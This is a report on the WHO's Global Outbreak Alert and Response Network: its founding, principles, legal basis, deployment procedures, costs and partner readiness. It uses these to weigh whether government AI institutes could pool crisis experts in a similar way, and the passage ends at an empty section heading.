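# The WHO Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network as a Model for Pooling AI Crisis Experts

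## What GOARN is and why it is compared with AI institutes

The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) is a standing arrangement through which more than 310 institutions lend outbreak specialists to countries that ask for help. These partners include health ministries, universities, laboratories, United Nations (UN) agencies and charities. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has coordinated the lending from Geneva since April 2000.

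GOARN addresses a staffing problem. People who can trace the contacts of an Ebola patient, or run a safe laboratory in a district hospital, are scarce, and they work for many employers in many countries, mostly on other things. When an outbreak begins, one town may need dozens of them within days. Few countries could afford to keep that many specialists waiting, so they borrow them. Governments that test advanced AI systems may come to face a similar problem, with a sudden failure, a small technical staff, and most of the people who understand the failure working for other employers. Whether GOARN's way of pooling experts would help them depends first on how it works and how well it has worked for outbreaks.

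### Why the WHO founded the network

Foreign experts travelled to outbreaks long before 2000, but nobody had settled who was in charge when they arrived. Devex's *Ebola's lessons* describes the international investigators at the first known Ebola outbreak, in Zaire in 1976, as "a team of rivals" who competed for the standing of their institutions and countries. The investigation was small enough that, despite this rivalry, they identified the virus and ended the epidemic within a few months, after almost 300 deaths.

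By the 1990s there were many more outbreaks to investigate. Heymann and Rodier (2001), in *Hot Spots in a Wired World*, counted at least 33 new pathogens over three decades, including HIV, and described how air travel and trade carried old diseases to new continents. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later reported that in 1995 both the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, and a US government science council had judged the world's disease surveillance inadequate. Many organisations also sent teams to the same emergency without coordinating them, according to WHO's *GOARN marks 25 years of advancing global health emergency preparedness and response* (2025). Mackenzie, Drury and colleagues (2014), in *The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*, call the earlier operations "sometimes chaotic and fragmented".

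Most of this history comes from people who built or ran the network. Heymann and Rodier worked at the WHO, Mackenzie chaired GOARN's steering committee and Drury managed GOARN. The 1995 findings are more independent, but they concern how outbreaks were detected and include little about the teams sent to fight them. The claim that responses were badly coordinated is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from the founders.

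The WHO had been building a system to detect and verify outbreaks since 1997, and its staff had drafted a framework for a global network of technical institutions. It presented the idea to 121 representatives of 67 institutions in Geneva from 26 to 28 April 2000. The representatives concluded that no single organisation had all the capacity needed for a major outbreak, and that outbreaks were too numerous and too scattered for any one organisation to cover. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, they agreed that members would be institutions rather than individuals, that the WHO would coordinate the network and provide its secretariat, and that a committee of about 20 partners would guide the work. The World Health Assembly endorsed the network in May 2001.

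By then GOARN had been through its first large test. *The Role of Networks* (Arthur, 2002), a set of WHO slides, gives a daily account. On Sunday 8 October 2000, two student nurses died with fever and bleeding at a hospital in Gulu, in northern Uganda. The WHO's country office heard on Tuesday. On Friday a South African laboratory reported Ebola, and the WHO sent a message to its partners the same day. On Monday 16 October the WHO received a formal request to coordinate the international response, and a team left Geneva. The outbreak reached 425 cases, the most recorded for Ebola until then. In total, 120 international staff from 22 institutions worked there alongside about 500 Ugandan staff and volunteers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran a laboratory in one of Gulu's two main hospitals, so doctors no longer had to wait for results from abroad.

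According to *Make science evolve into a One Health approach*, a white paper on joining human and animal health, the WHO relies on partners for response teams, and partners rely on the WHO for leadership, information, logistics and security. GOARN also gives large partners access to outbreaks. Arthur, who later led outbreak detection at CDC, explained that the network lets the agency take part in responses where the affected country has not asked it directly.

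### The guiding principles

The partners wrote down their working rules in 2000. WHO's *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) strategy 2022-2026* (2023) contains the current version, which differs from the original only in small ways. In outline, the ten principles are:

1. The WHO and the states concerned quickly verify events that may spread across borders, and the WHO shares what it learns with states and, where needed, with GOARN.
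2. The Operational Support Team, the WHO staff who run GOARN from day to day, rapidly coordinates requests from affected states.
3. The most suitable experts should reach the country as fast as possible.
4. The international team fits its work into the national effort and offers strong technical leadership within it.
5. Partners get a fair chance to take part in international responses.
6. Partners do all they can to coordinate their own contributions.
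7. The network recognises that charities and other non-governmental organisations often reach people whom nobody else reaches, and it respects every partner's independence.
8. Trainees in field epidemiology, the practical study of how disease spreads, join responses and learn from them.
9. After an outbreak, the network helps to build national and regional capacity against the next one.
10. Every response respects ethical standards, human rights, local law and culture, and protects people from sexual exploitation and abuse.

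Much of this concerns how foreign teams should behave as guests. They come to support a national effort and should leave some lasting benefit. But the principles set no deadline in days, no minimum number of staff for a partner to keep ready, and no rule for choosing between two countries that need the same expert in the same week. They also do not require partners to lend experts, so GOARN's record depends heavily on how willing its partners are when an emergency comes.

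### The International Health Regulations and emergency declarations

Requests for help rest on the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report health threats to the WHO. The World Health Assembly adopted them under that name in 1969 to stop the spread of six diseases (Congressional Research Service, *International Health Regulations Amendments*). After the 2003 SARS epidemic, the Assembly rewrote them to cover illness of any origin that could do significant harm to people. This 2005 revision took effect in mid-2007. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory as a possible international emergency. The Regulations had 196 states parties when the latest amendments took effect in September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The United States rejected those amendments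 and is not bound by them, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental body of developing countries.

Article 13 is the part of the International Health Regulations that matters most for GOARN. Under the 2005 text, the WHO must give technical guidance and assistance when a state asks for it, which can include sending international teams of experts. The WHO may also offer such help before a state asks. Mackenzie and colleagues expected GOARN to do most of this work. Neither provision lets the WHO send a team that the state does not want, and every GOARN mission up to 2014 began with an invitation or request from the affected country. GOARN predates the 2005 Regulations by five years, so its lending of experts worked before it had this legal basis. The Regulations added a duty for the WHO to respond and a regular channel for states to request help.

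The same law made information harder to share. Before 2007, the WHO circulated a weekly list of outbreaks under investigation to health authorities, charities and research centres, many of them GOARN partners. The revised Regulations added confidentiality requirements, and the WHO stopped the list. Partners now see alerts and requests on a restricted website but have no special access to what the WHO tells governments in confidence. So an institution may have to decide whether to lend its staff while knowing less about the outbreak than governments do.

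The WHO Director-General, advised by outside experts, raises a formal alarm by declaring a public health emergency of international concern when an extraordinary event risks spreading disease to other states and may need a coordinated international response. The WHO then issues non-binding recommendations to states. The amendments added a higher level, the pandemic emergency, for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies.

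GOARN can act on a request, without waiting for the WHO to declare an international emergency. Its experts went to Papua New Guinea for cholera in 2009, to Fiji after a cyclone in 2016 and to South Africa for listeriosis in 2018, all without such a declaration. Being able to act without one is among the more attractive features of the design, because a declaration can come late. Kralev's *Health Diplomacy Lessons from the Last Ebola Outbreak* points out that in the 2026 Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, the virus spread undetected for weeks before the WHO declared an emergency.

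### How large the network is

From 28 April 2000 to 31 December 2024, GOARN sent 3,635 experts to 184 operations in 118 countries, areas and territories, according to totals from its internal database in *Twenty-four years of response* (Salmon and Effler, 2025). The experts worked about 121,000 person-days, where a person-day is one expert on mission for one day.

The period lasted just over 9,000 days. Dividing one number by the other gives the average number of GOARN experts on mission at any one time:

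121,000 person-days ÷ 9,014 days ≈ 13 experts

Thirteen is very few people for the whole world. It would be one expert in the field for every 23 institutions if the network had had its present 310 partners throughout. The same totals imply about 20 experts per operation and an average mission of about 33 days, which is within the four to six weeks that Salmon and Effler describe as typical.

The global figure of 3,635 experts is probably a count of deployments, GOARN's term for one person's mission. A person can make several deployments, so the number of different people is probably lower. In the Western Pacific, the region that Salmon and Effler study in detail, 349 people made 408 deployments, yet a breakdown labelled as individuals adds up to 408. The WHO's anniversary release of April 2025 gives slightly different totals, with more than 3,645 responders and over 175 emergencies in 114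 countries.

Deployments also varied widely around this average. The Uganda outbreak alone drew 120 international staff, and in quiet months the network may have had almost nobody in the field. A small deployment can still succeed, because a single laboratory scientist can matter a great deal where there was none before. Ugandans outnumbered foreigners by about four to one in Gulu, and the WHO now says that GOARN brings in only the expertise that a country lacks. But the figures do show that GOARN could not take over a large response as an international reserve, and instead fills gaps in an effort that others must staff.

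### What an AI institute is, and why it might need to borrow

An AI institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a government technical body that tests advanced AI systems. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes the first such institutes as specialised, focused on safety and attached to government, but without direct regulatory power. Institutes vary in funding and structure. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists $37 million in setup funding for Singapore's institute, and describes a French evaluation centre that draws on a computer science institute and a measurement laboratory. A serious incident could require experts in model behaviour, computer intrusions and, if the danger were biological, biology, perhaps all in the same week. A small institute is unlikely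 to employ all of them. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that institutes could specialise. This may widen the gap, because each institute would then lack skills that another had.

*Safer together* also argues that a coordinated network of institutes could respond quickly across borders when AI systems fail, with agreed ways to share data and communicate in an emergency. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommends that governments give the institutes formal mandates for crisis response and the money to carry them out. Neither proposal settles where the extra experts would come from. GOARN is a useful case because it has had to find such experts for about 25 years, and its coordinator employs few of the experts it sends.

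The comparison has limits. A country with an outbreak can ask for help, but a dangerous AI system may run on a company's servers in one country while doing harm in several others. It is unclear which government would then make the request, or whether the company would let the borrowed experts in. Access to the system may matter more than travel. But AI experts might be able to do useful work from home, which would remove some of the logistics that GOARN depends on the WHO to provide.

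The more practical questions have to be answered from GOARN's record. SARS in 2003 and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 are very different tests of how quickly experts arrive once a country asks, and of what happens when the country or the WHO is slow to see the danger. COVID-19 is the hard case for whether lending can survive an emergency that also strikes the lenders, and it is probably the closest to an AI crisis in which every institute faced the same failing model at once. The epidemics in eastern Congo raise a further difficulty, since experts may be available and willing but unable to work safely where the outbreak is. Each case also raises the question of how much the borrowed experts added to what local staff and the WHO's own people would have done without them.

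## From a country's request to an expert's arrival

GOARN borrows its experts from other employers, so for every deployment the WHO has to find a suitable person, an employer willing to release them and a government willing to receive them. Loi (2025), in *IOA Network Session*, describes five stages: the WHO identifies an event, it raises an alert, the country's health authorities ask for help through the WHO, partners offer experts, and the people the country picks travel under a WHO contract. Salmon, Brinkwirth and colleagues (2024), in *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe the later stages in more detail. Loi manages GOARN's operations and co-wrote both accounts, so they are good evidence of how the WHO intends the process to run, but not an independent check on how well it runs.

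### How an outbreak becomes a request

The work starts before any country asks for help. WHO staff scan news reports and other sources every day of the year for signs of an outbreak. They then check what they find with the national authorities through the WHO's regional and country offices, according to *Global public health intelligence*, a paper on the WHO's operational practices. If they verify the event, they assess the risk. The WHO aims to finish a rapid risk assessment within 24 hours of verification, although it does not carry out a full assessment every time.

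Checking a report and offering help overlap. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes the first years of the WHO's verification system, when staff routinely offered assistance while they were still trying to confirm a report. They might name a suitable laboratory or offer a field team. So a government under pressure has to agree to GOARN's help, but it doesn't have to know beforehand that the network exists.

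If the government wants experts, it and the WHO identify the tasks that the government's own staff cannot cover. They also agree on written terms of reference, which describe what each visiting expert will do. In a large emergency, the WHO sets up an incident management support team to run its part of the response, and the national authorities make their request through that team. GOARN's Operational Support Team in Geneva then sends partners a request for assistance that lists the job, the qualifications, the location and the minimum stay.

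ACIPC, the Australasian College for Infection Prevention and Control, is a GOARN partner and passed on one of these requests, for help with a cholera outbreak, to its members. GOARN was looking for field epidemiologists, people to run health operations and people to manage information. Candidates needed a relevant degree, a postgraduate qualification or equivalent experience, knowledge of their field as it applies to cholera, at least five years of outbreak work and fluent English. They had to be free for at least six weeks. Earlier work for the WHO or another UN agency was an advantage.

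ACIPC circulated another request for help with an emergency across seven countries in and around the Horn of Africa, including Somalia, Sudan and Uganda. It also set a minimum of six weeks. It asked for excellent French for posts in French-speaking countries, and for experience in managing complex health emergencies, preferably in the countries concerned.

Requirements this exact should save time later, because a focal point can quickly see whether the institution has anyone to offer. They also greatly reduce the number of candidates. Many epidemiologists understand cholera, but far fewer have five years of outbreak experience and can leave their job for six weeks at short notice.

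### Who decides which expert goes

Every partner's focal point receives the request at the same time through the GOARN Knowledge Platform, a restricted website. Suppose an epidemiologist who works at an Australian hospital and belongs to ACIPC reads the cholera request and wants to go.

She first needs her employer's consent. In many partner institutions the focal point works for the same organisation as the applicant and can find out whether her department will release her. Most members of a professional association such as ACIPC presumably work for hospitals and health services, so those employers, rather than the association, would lose a member of staff and go on paying her. The association can therefore easily pass a request on to its members, but it cannot promise to send anyone.

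The expert's offer goes onto the platform with her CV, the dates she is free and the longest she could stay. WHO's terms for volunteers, *Important information on Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) Missions* (2018), allow either the focal point or the expert to submit an offer. They rule out offers sent by email and offers from people with no link to a partner institution. Salmon and colleagues describe focal points as the ones who upload offers and certify that the person meets the requirements.

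The Operational Support Team screens the offers and forwards those that meet every requirement to the WHO's regional or country office. That office shows them to the national authorities, who choose among them. According to Loi, only the person they select receives a confirmation email, so the hospital that has rearranged its rota for our epidemiologist may not learn straight away that the country chose somebody else.

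Salmon and colleagues found that many of the people whom partners proposed during COVID-19 did not meet the minimum requirements, for example because they had never worked in an international outbreak team. The paper suggests that less experienced staff may have seen the pandemic as a chance to gain that experience. It also found that focal points varied in how well they knew the process, and that institutions with an international mandate were better at proposing people and supporting them. A focal point's certificate was evidently not enough to keep unsuitable offers out, so a small office in Geneva that was already very busy had to screen them.

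The expert, the employer, the WHO and the receiving government must all agree to a deployment. The government's approval is probably the hardest of these to give up, even though it adds a step. The visitors will be working inside that country's response, often with confidential information about patients, and officials have less reason to resent people they chose. But the government can choose only among the people on offer, so it can't get a French-speaking epidemiologist if no partner puts one forward.

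### The one-dollar contract and who pays

An expert on a GOARN mission works for the WHO, but her employer at home keeps paying her salary. She signs the WHO's standard contract for short-term consultants, which has a nominal value of one US dollar under the 2018 terms. The contract brings her under the WHO's insurance and the UN's security system, as if she were a WHO employee on a mission.

| Cost | Who bears it |
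|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | Home institution |
| Backfill, the cover for her ordinary work | Home institution |
| Her normal health and accident insurance | Home institution |
| Economy air fare and other required travel | WHO |
| Daily allowance for lodging, food and local transport | WHO |
| Basic insurance during the mission | WHO |
| Optional extra insurance against illness | The expert |

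The home institution's share of the cost can easily be the larger one. For an epidemiologist earning a hypothetical $120,000 a year, six weeks of salary comes to about $13,800, which the employer pays without receiving her work. If it hires a replacement at the same rate, it pays that amount again. The 2018 terms list salary and insurance among the institution's duties, but not cover for the expert's work, which GOARN now expects partners to arrange. An employer that arranges no cover spends less, but the expert's work then falls to her colleagues or goes undone.

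This way of sharing costs is cheap for the WHO and for the country that receives the help, but the institutions best able to lend staff are those that can pay an employee's salary for six weeks in return for only experience and standing. A national public health agency can often do that, while a small charity or a university department funded by research grants may find it much harder.

These experts travel to outbreaks of dangerous diseases, but in 2018 their basic insurance did not cover death from illness. An expert who wanted that cover had to buy it herself, for $3.21 a day, unless her employer's insurance already provided it. The basic policy, which cost the WHO $1.30 a day, paid up to $50,000 for treatment after an accident or an emergency illness, including at most $10,000 for medical evacuation. It also paid a lump sum of about $437,000 for accidental death, and a share of that sum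 for permanent disability from an accident or an illness.

That is a strange gap for a network whose experts work near Ebola and cholera. At the 2018 rate, the extra cover for a six-week mission cost only about $135. WHO expected home institutions to keep their own policies running, so many experts probably had better protection than the basic policy gave. But that protection depended on their employer, so two people doing the same job in the same ward could have had very different cover.

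Before leaving, the expert gets a medical check from her own doctor, completes two online UN security courses and takes GOARN's compulsory pre-deployment training. The UN's security department must clear her travel. WHO staff in the region and the country brief her on the outbreak. None of this is onerous, and an expert could do some of it before any outbreak begins.

Experts sometimes go to the WHO's headquarters in Geneva instead of to an affected country, and then work under a different contract, as temporary advisers. The October 2023 version of the WHO's staff manual normally limits these contracts to 60 days, but allows up to 90 days in any 180-day period in exceptional cases.

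### Whom the expert answers to

In the field, our epidemiologist joins a response led by the country's health ministry. A WHO representative or team leader supervises her, and she reports first to the WHO's country office. If that office's rules conflict with her home hospital's, she follows the WHO's. Everyone who arrives through GOARN has the same line of command, which solves much of the old problem of rival teams. Her hospital gives up control over her for the length of the mission but keeps paying her.

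It gives up some control over publication too. Under the 2018 terms, an expert may publish a scientific paper on the mission only after the incident management team in the country, WHO headquarters and the Operational Support Team have all cleared it. The WHO also strongly recommends that partners clear press releases and social media posts with it. There are good reasons for this, since patients have a right to privacy and a government that has opened its hospitals to foreigners will not want one of them to publish an article about its failings soon afterwards. But researchers depend on publication for their careers, and needing three clearances could deter some of the experts GOARN most wants.

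At the end of the mission the expert writes a report, and GOARN may invite her to a debriefing. The incident manager in the country, or a delegate, has to clear the report before she sends it to Geneva. The health ministry, the WHO and other GOARN partners can then usually read it. The network needs these reports to learn what went wrong, but the person who clears them often ran the response they describe, and an expert who hopes for another mission has some reason to be polite. Salmon and colleagues drew on separate debriefings with returning experts, which may be a better place for blunt criticism.

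### How long experts stay

The WHO has come to expect longer missions. In 2014, Mackenzie and colleagues wrote that most deployments lasted one to four weeks. The 2018 terms listed four to six weeks as typical, and by 2023 the WHO's manual listed four to eight weeks.

Actual stays have been shorter than the recent guidance suggests. Across the 408 deployments to, from or within the Western Pacific, the median stay was 27 days, and the middle half lasted between 16 and 42 days. Six weeks was the minimum in both of the requests that ACIPC circulated, but about three-quarters of the deployments lasted no longer than that. These figures mix missions from 2003 with missions from 2024, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, GOARN now seems to ask for longer stays than most of its past experts in the region made.

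COVID-19 pushed the numbers up. Salmon and colleagues counted 89 pandemic deployments to and within the Western Pacific, with a median of 36 days and a range from 8 to 139. The deployments totalled 4,558 days in the field, an average of about 51 days, which is well above the median because some experts stayed for months. In a later extract from the same database, the longest pandemic stay is 191 days, so the records are not perfectly consistent.

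Short stays add work that the cost table does not show. Keeping one post filled for six months takes about seven people who stay for 27 days each, or between four and five who stay for 42. Every replacement requires another offer, another choice by the ministry, another contract and another flight, and each newcomer has to learn who is who. Salmon and colleagues report that longer missions gave experts a better understanding of local conditions and more time to earn their counterparts' trust, but ruled out many people who could not leave their jobs for that long. A request for eight weeks may therefore bring a more useful expert, but it also raises the risk that nobody will be available.

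### How quickly experts arrive

Experts' length of stay is well documented, but published accounts of GOARN apparently contain no series of measured times from request to arrival. They offer only targets, single cases and general praise, although speed of arrival matters at least as much as length of stay in an outbreak.

The best-known case is the Ebola outbreak in Uganda in 2000. A team left Geneva on the day of Uganda's formal request, so the WHO must have begun preparing earlier. The case shows that GOARN can move within days, but not how long the delay usually is, because Ebola is about the most alarming diagnosis the WHO can receive, and people are more likely to remember fast responses.

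In 2011, Sondorp and three colleagues carried out an independent evaluation of GOARN's first nine years for its steering committee. According to a summary by Mackenzie and colleagues, the evaluation found GOARN capable and effective, partly because it deployed experts rapidly when and where countries needed them. This summary is weak evidence about speed because it gives no number of days for "rapidly", and Mackenzie had chaired the committee that commissioned the evaluation.

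The deadlines in the WHO's emergency rules run from grading, when the WHO assigns an emergency a level that reflects how large a response it needs, rather than from a country's request. Under the WHO's procedures for the two highest grades, its country office has 24 hours to reassign its own staff and prepare for surge personnel to arrive. The office can meet that deadline before any foreign expert has set out. The WHO's 2024 Emergency Response Framework also has a chapter of performance standards, but someone still has to record whether they are met.

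Researchers have timed the steps that come before a request. Grein and colleagues studied 246 outbreaks the WHO tracked between July 1997 and July 1999. For the 134 with a known starting date, the median time from the start of the outbreak to the first report reaching the WHO was 18 days. It was around two weeks for haemorrhagic fevers, the group that includes Ebola, and more than 50 days for acute respiratory disease. Once a report arrived, the WHO usually verified important events within 48 hours.

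These figures are old, and online news and mobile phones have presumably shortened the first delay since. Still, if an outbreak has been spreading for 18 days before anyone in Geneva hears of it, hearing a week earlier would help more than cutting an epidemiologist's journey from six days to three. A country's delay in asking for help can also be longer than any delay caused by contracts or visas.

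In 2000, the year GOARN began, Grein and colleagues proposed that the WHO start measuring the time between the first report of an outbreak and the start of investigation and control. GOARN's database now holds the start date of each operation and the dates of each deployment, so GOARN staff could calculate at least a rough delay for hundreds of missions. The published analyses of the Western Pacific data use those records to report how long experts stayed. Salmon and colleagues also list what slowed deployments during the pandemic, including closed borders, late visas and illness among the chosen experts, but they don't give the number of days lost.

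Anyone who copies GOARN is therefore copying a procedure whose usual speed is unknown. This is a particular problem for AI institutes, since a failing AI system might do most of its damage in hours or days. It also makes it hard to know what to improve. Getting employers' agreement in advance would help if they take a week to release people, but not if ministries take a week to choose among the candidates. Salmon and colleagues recommend that each partner keep a roster of ready staff, which sounds sensible, but nobody can tell from published figures how many days it would save.

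A new network could easily avoid this gap by having its coordinator record six dates for each mission: when the request went out, when the first suitable offer came in, when the host chose an expert, when the employer released her, when she arrived and when she began useful work. The last two can be far apart if she has to wait for a laboratory, a vehicle or a password.

### What partners may know before they lend

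Until 2007, many institutions could prepare sooner because they learned of outbreaks before a request came, from the WHO's weekly Outbreak Verification List, which had about 800 subscribers. The list was valuable because it was early, with a median of three days between the WHO's first report of an outbreak and its appearance on the list. It included events that the WHO was still checking and that governments had not officially confirmed, so the WHO kept it from the general public.

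In a survey that Grein and colleagues cite, 72% of the recipients who replied called the list very useful or indispensable, and 70% named it as their first source of information about a given event. Of the 246 outbreaks the list carried in two years, the WHO was unable to substantiate only two. The people who reported these figures worked on the list, but a false alarm rate below 1% is impressive even if they were somewhat generous to themselves.

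Mackenzie and colleagues describe the confidentiality requirements that ended the list as implicit in the revised International Health Regulations. This suggests the WHO stopped the list because of how it interpreted its new duties, not because an article forbade it. GOARN's restricted website only partly replaced the list, because it doesn't show partners what the WHO tells governments in confidence.

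The public gets even less information from the WHO's main public record, a bulletin called Disease Outbreak News. According to *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic*, it carried 2,789 reports between January 1996 and December 2019, or about 116 a year. The old list covered about 123 outbreaks a year in the period that Grein and colleagues studied. The bulletin probably covered fewer, because it can report on the same outbreak several times. When the list was running, the bulletin also left out anything that officials had not confirmed.

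A false rumour of plague can empty a country's hotels and stop its exports, which Grein and colleagues gave as a reason for checking reports before spreading them. A government that expects its early warnings to reach 800 inboxes may also decide to warn the WHO later, or to say less. The delay before the first report was the longest anyone measured, so withholding early warnings from partners could be worthwhile if it persuades governments to speak up sooner, though it is much harder to establish whether it has done so.

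The burden falls unevenly on partners. A laboratory that read about a suspected haemorrhagic fever on the old list could check which of its staff were free before anyone asked. Now it depends on GOARN's alerts, the press and its own contacts. A health ministry that belongs to GOARN may also hear through its government, which receives the WHO's confidential messages as a party to the Regulations. Universities and charities don't receive those messages, though they too must decide whether to send staff.

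## Which institutions belong and how many can send staff

Many GOARN partners have never sent anyone to an outbreak. The membership list names institutions that are willing to be asked for staff. It is not a roster of people who have already been vetted and can leave at short notice, so a long list does not mean that many such people are available.

### Who belongs

GOARN began with about 60 institutions, according to *GOARN*, a chapter of WHO's staff manual. By 2014, Mackenzie and colleagues counted 153 institutions and 37 specialist networks, with another 355 members between them. The total had passed 390 by August 2026, according to WHO's *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026).

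Salmon and Effler list the 24 GOARN partners that Australia had at the end of 2024, including the federal health department's emergency branch, a large Sydney hospital, several universities, an animal disease laboratory, a consortium of veterinary epidemiologists and the Australian branch of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Each counts as one partner, whether it employs many outbreak specialists or hardly any. The growth in membership is therefore a poor guide to how many experts GOARN could send at short notice.

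### Whether GOARN is independent of the WHO

A 21-member Steering Committee governs the network. The WHO has one permanent seat and partners hold the other 20. Between 2018 and 2022 the members included people from the US and Chinese disease control agencies, the Red Cross federation, the UN children's fund and the Institut Pasteur in Dakar. The committee approves GOARN's work plan, oversees its working groups and decides which institutions may join. Its leaders also come from partners. According to UK-PHRST's *Ed Newman appointed GOARN Steering Committee co-chair*, the chair went to the Eastern Mediterranean Public Health Network and the two deputy posts went to Médecins Sans Frontières and the UK's rapid support team.

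On paper, then, partners could outvote the WHO by 20 to one, but the committee has little to do with individual emergencies. In its early years it reviewed field missions and suggested changes. Mackenzie and colleagues report that as missions multiplied and money for meetings ran short, it turned mainly to advising on the network's development. The WHO runs the missions and raises much of the money.

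Mackenzie and colleagues acknowledged that this raises the question of whether the WHO is one partner among many or GOARN is a WHO initiative. Some official descriptions support the second view. GOARN's website calls it "a WHO network", and in 2003 the World Health Assembly described it as the operational arm of the global response to outbreaks.

In the 2011 external evaluation, most partners thought the balance between independence and integration into the WHO's operations was about right, and most also regarded the WHO as the dominant partner. *The promise and challenge of global network governance*, a 2012 article by Ansell, Sondorp and Stevens, discusses the same issue, but all three had also worked on the evaluation, so the two works are not independent assessments. Partners who had lost patience with the arrangement may have been less likely to take part in the evaluation. The countries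 that borrow experts could also see it differently, and they have had less of a say. The WHO acknowledges that nobody specifically sought countries' opinions while preparing GOARN's strategy for 2022 to 2026.

Both descriptions are partly right. The WHO largely controls how a mission runs, because it issues the contracts and supervises the experts in the field. But it cannot order a university in Singapore to release a virologist, so partners control whether there is anyone to send. This gives partners only weak independence. A partner that dislikes how the WHO handles an outbreak can decline to send staff, but it has no obvious way to run a GOARN mission without the WHO.

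GOARN's close tie to the WHO is mostly an advantage for member states. A health minister already knows the WHO's country office and can ask it for help without negotiating with dozens of foreign institutes. But a government's quarrel with the WHO can also put its experts' participation in GOARN in doubt. This matters more now that the United States has left the WHO, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has been one of GOARN's largest suppliers of staff.

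### How many partners say they are ready

The most direct evidence on readiness comes from Parry, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Outbreak response capacity of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*. In May 2022 they held two online discussions with 66 people from partner institutions in the Western Pacific. They wrote a questionnaire based on the concerns raised there and sent it in July to the focal points of all 85 partners in the WHO's South-East Asia and Western Pacific regions. Each institution could answer once, and 47 (55%) did.

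Of those 47 partners, 21 (45%) had sent staff on an international GOARN response since joining. Nineteen (40%) said they were ready to deploy someone immediately, and 14 (30%) had no arrangements to enable staff to deploy. Only 18 said they kept paying staff during deployment, and only nine said they hired or assigned someone to cover the absent person's work, although GOARN expects both of every partner that lends an expert.

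These figures probably overstate the network's readiness. An institution that takes GOARN seriously is more likely to answer a questionnaire about it than one whose focal point has left or lost interest. Parry and colleagues don't discuss this among their study's limitations. Two of the five researchers were also the WHO's regional contacts for GOARN, so partners were in effect describing their readiness to the organisation that would ask them for staff. Each institution also judged for itself whether it was "ready", and nobody checked by asking it to name someone it could send.

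If none of the 38 partners that did not respond was ready, the share falls from 40% to 22% (19 of 85). If the rest of the world resembles these two regions, which is a large assumption, roughly 90 to 160 of the present 390 partners could send someone immediately. The survey counted institutions, not the staff they could spare, so many of these partners may be able to send only one person.

Deployment records offer a rough check that doesn't depend on who answers a questionnaire. Salmon and Effler's tables cover missions from the Western Pacific to the rest of the world as well as missions inside it, so they should include most Australian deployments. Australia has supplied more experts than any other country in the region, yet 11 of its 24 partners at the end of 2024 do not appear among the institutions recorded as having deployed anyone since 2000. Some of the 11 may have joined recently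 or sent people through a sister organisation.

Some institutions join GOARN and never send anyone, partly because many join for other reasons. In the survey, about three-quarters of partners gave training as a reason for taking part, 72% gave contact with other partners, and 64% gave international deployment. Roughly a third therefore did not list the network's central activity among their reasons. Their membership can still be useful, because a hospital that sends two nurses on a course gets better at handling an outbreak at home even if it never lends them. But its membership doesn't mean it will provide a nurse for an outbreak abroad.

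Other partners want to send people but can't. They told Parry and colleagues that they had too few staff with outbreak training, that contracts and money were hard to arrange, and that their institutions took a long time to approve a deployment. Staff had families and regular work, and the missions were often too long. Partners also needed the same people for outbreaks at home.

Some focal points did not know whether their institution could take part in deployments. Of 27 partners with laboratory skills, 11 said they could, six said they could not and ten were unsure. Partners that are unsure when there is no emergency are unlikely to give a quick answer during one. Both professional networks that answered said no, which fits the difficulty associations have in promising staff who work for someone else.

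### A few partners do most of the lending

Salmon and Effler found that 408 deployments to, from or within the Western Pacific between 2000 and 2024 came from 64 partners, and that ten of those partners supplied more than half.

| Partner | Deployments | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| WHO Regional Office for the Western Pacific | 39 | 10% |
| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 38 | 9% |
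| Australian Response MAE Network | 30 | 7% |
| National Institute of Infectious Diseases, Japan | 26 | 6% |
| GOARN's secretariat in Geneva | 24 | 6% |
| Next five partners together | 70 | 17% |
| Other 54 partners together | 181 | 44% |

Twenty of the 64 partners deployed staff only once in 24 years. The third-largest supplier of staff, a network linked to Australia's master's degree in applied epidemiology, was not listed under that name among Australia's partners at the end of 2024.

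The largest supplier is the WHO itself, which accounts for 69 of the 408 deployments, or about one in six. Its regional office in Manila made 39, the Geneva secretariat 24, and other WHO offices six. Moving its own people may well have been the fastest way to fill those posts. But these deployments are no evidence that outside institutions will release their staff, so any measure of how well borrowing works should exclude them.

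Supply is similarly concentrated by country. Partners in the Western Pacific made 226 of the deployments, and 80% of those came from Australia (95), Japan (47) and the Philippines (39). All of the Philippine deployments were from the WHO office in Manila. Excluding that office, Australia and Japan supplied about three-quarters of the region's deployments. These records cover only missions linked to the Western Pacific, so they can't show whether supply is as concentrated in Africa or Europe.

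Of the 349 people in the records, 309 deployed once and 40 deployed two to six times. Some of the 309 may also have gone on other missions that had no link with the region. Even so, GOARN seems to spend much effort preparing people whom it then uses only once. A network that could persuade more of them to return would gain experienced responders without recruiting new partners.

Epidemiology and surveillance account for half of the deployments (204 of 408), followed by laboratory work with 53. Salmon and Effler describe epidemiology as the expertise that countries requested most. They found comparatively few deployments in risk communication, logistics and coordination, and suggest that the network should strengthen its capacity in those fields. But deployment records only include requests that someone filled, so if a ministry asked for a logistician and no partner offered one, the request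 would not appear.

The 2022 survey makes a shortage of logistics staff plausible. Among the 47 partners that answered, 29 worked in surveillance and risk assessment and only two in logistics and supply chains. Public health institutes and universities need epidemiologists every day, but they have much less reason to employ people who can get generators and protective clothing through customs. A network like this can only send staff its members already employ, so adding more members of the same kind won't do much to relieve a shortage.

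### Training people and finding them sooner

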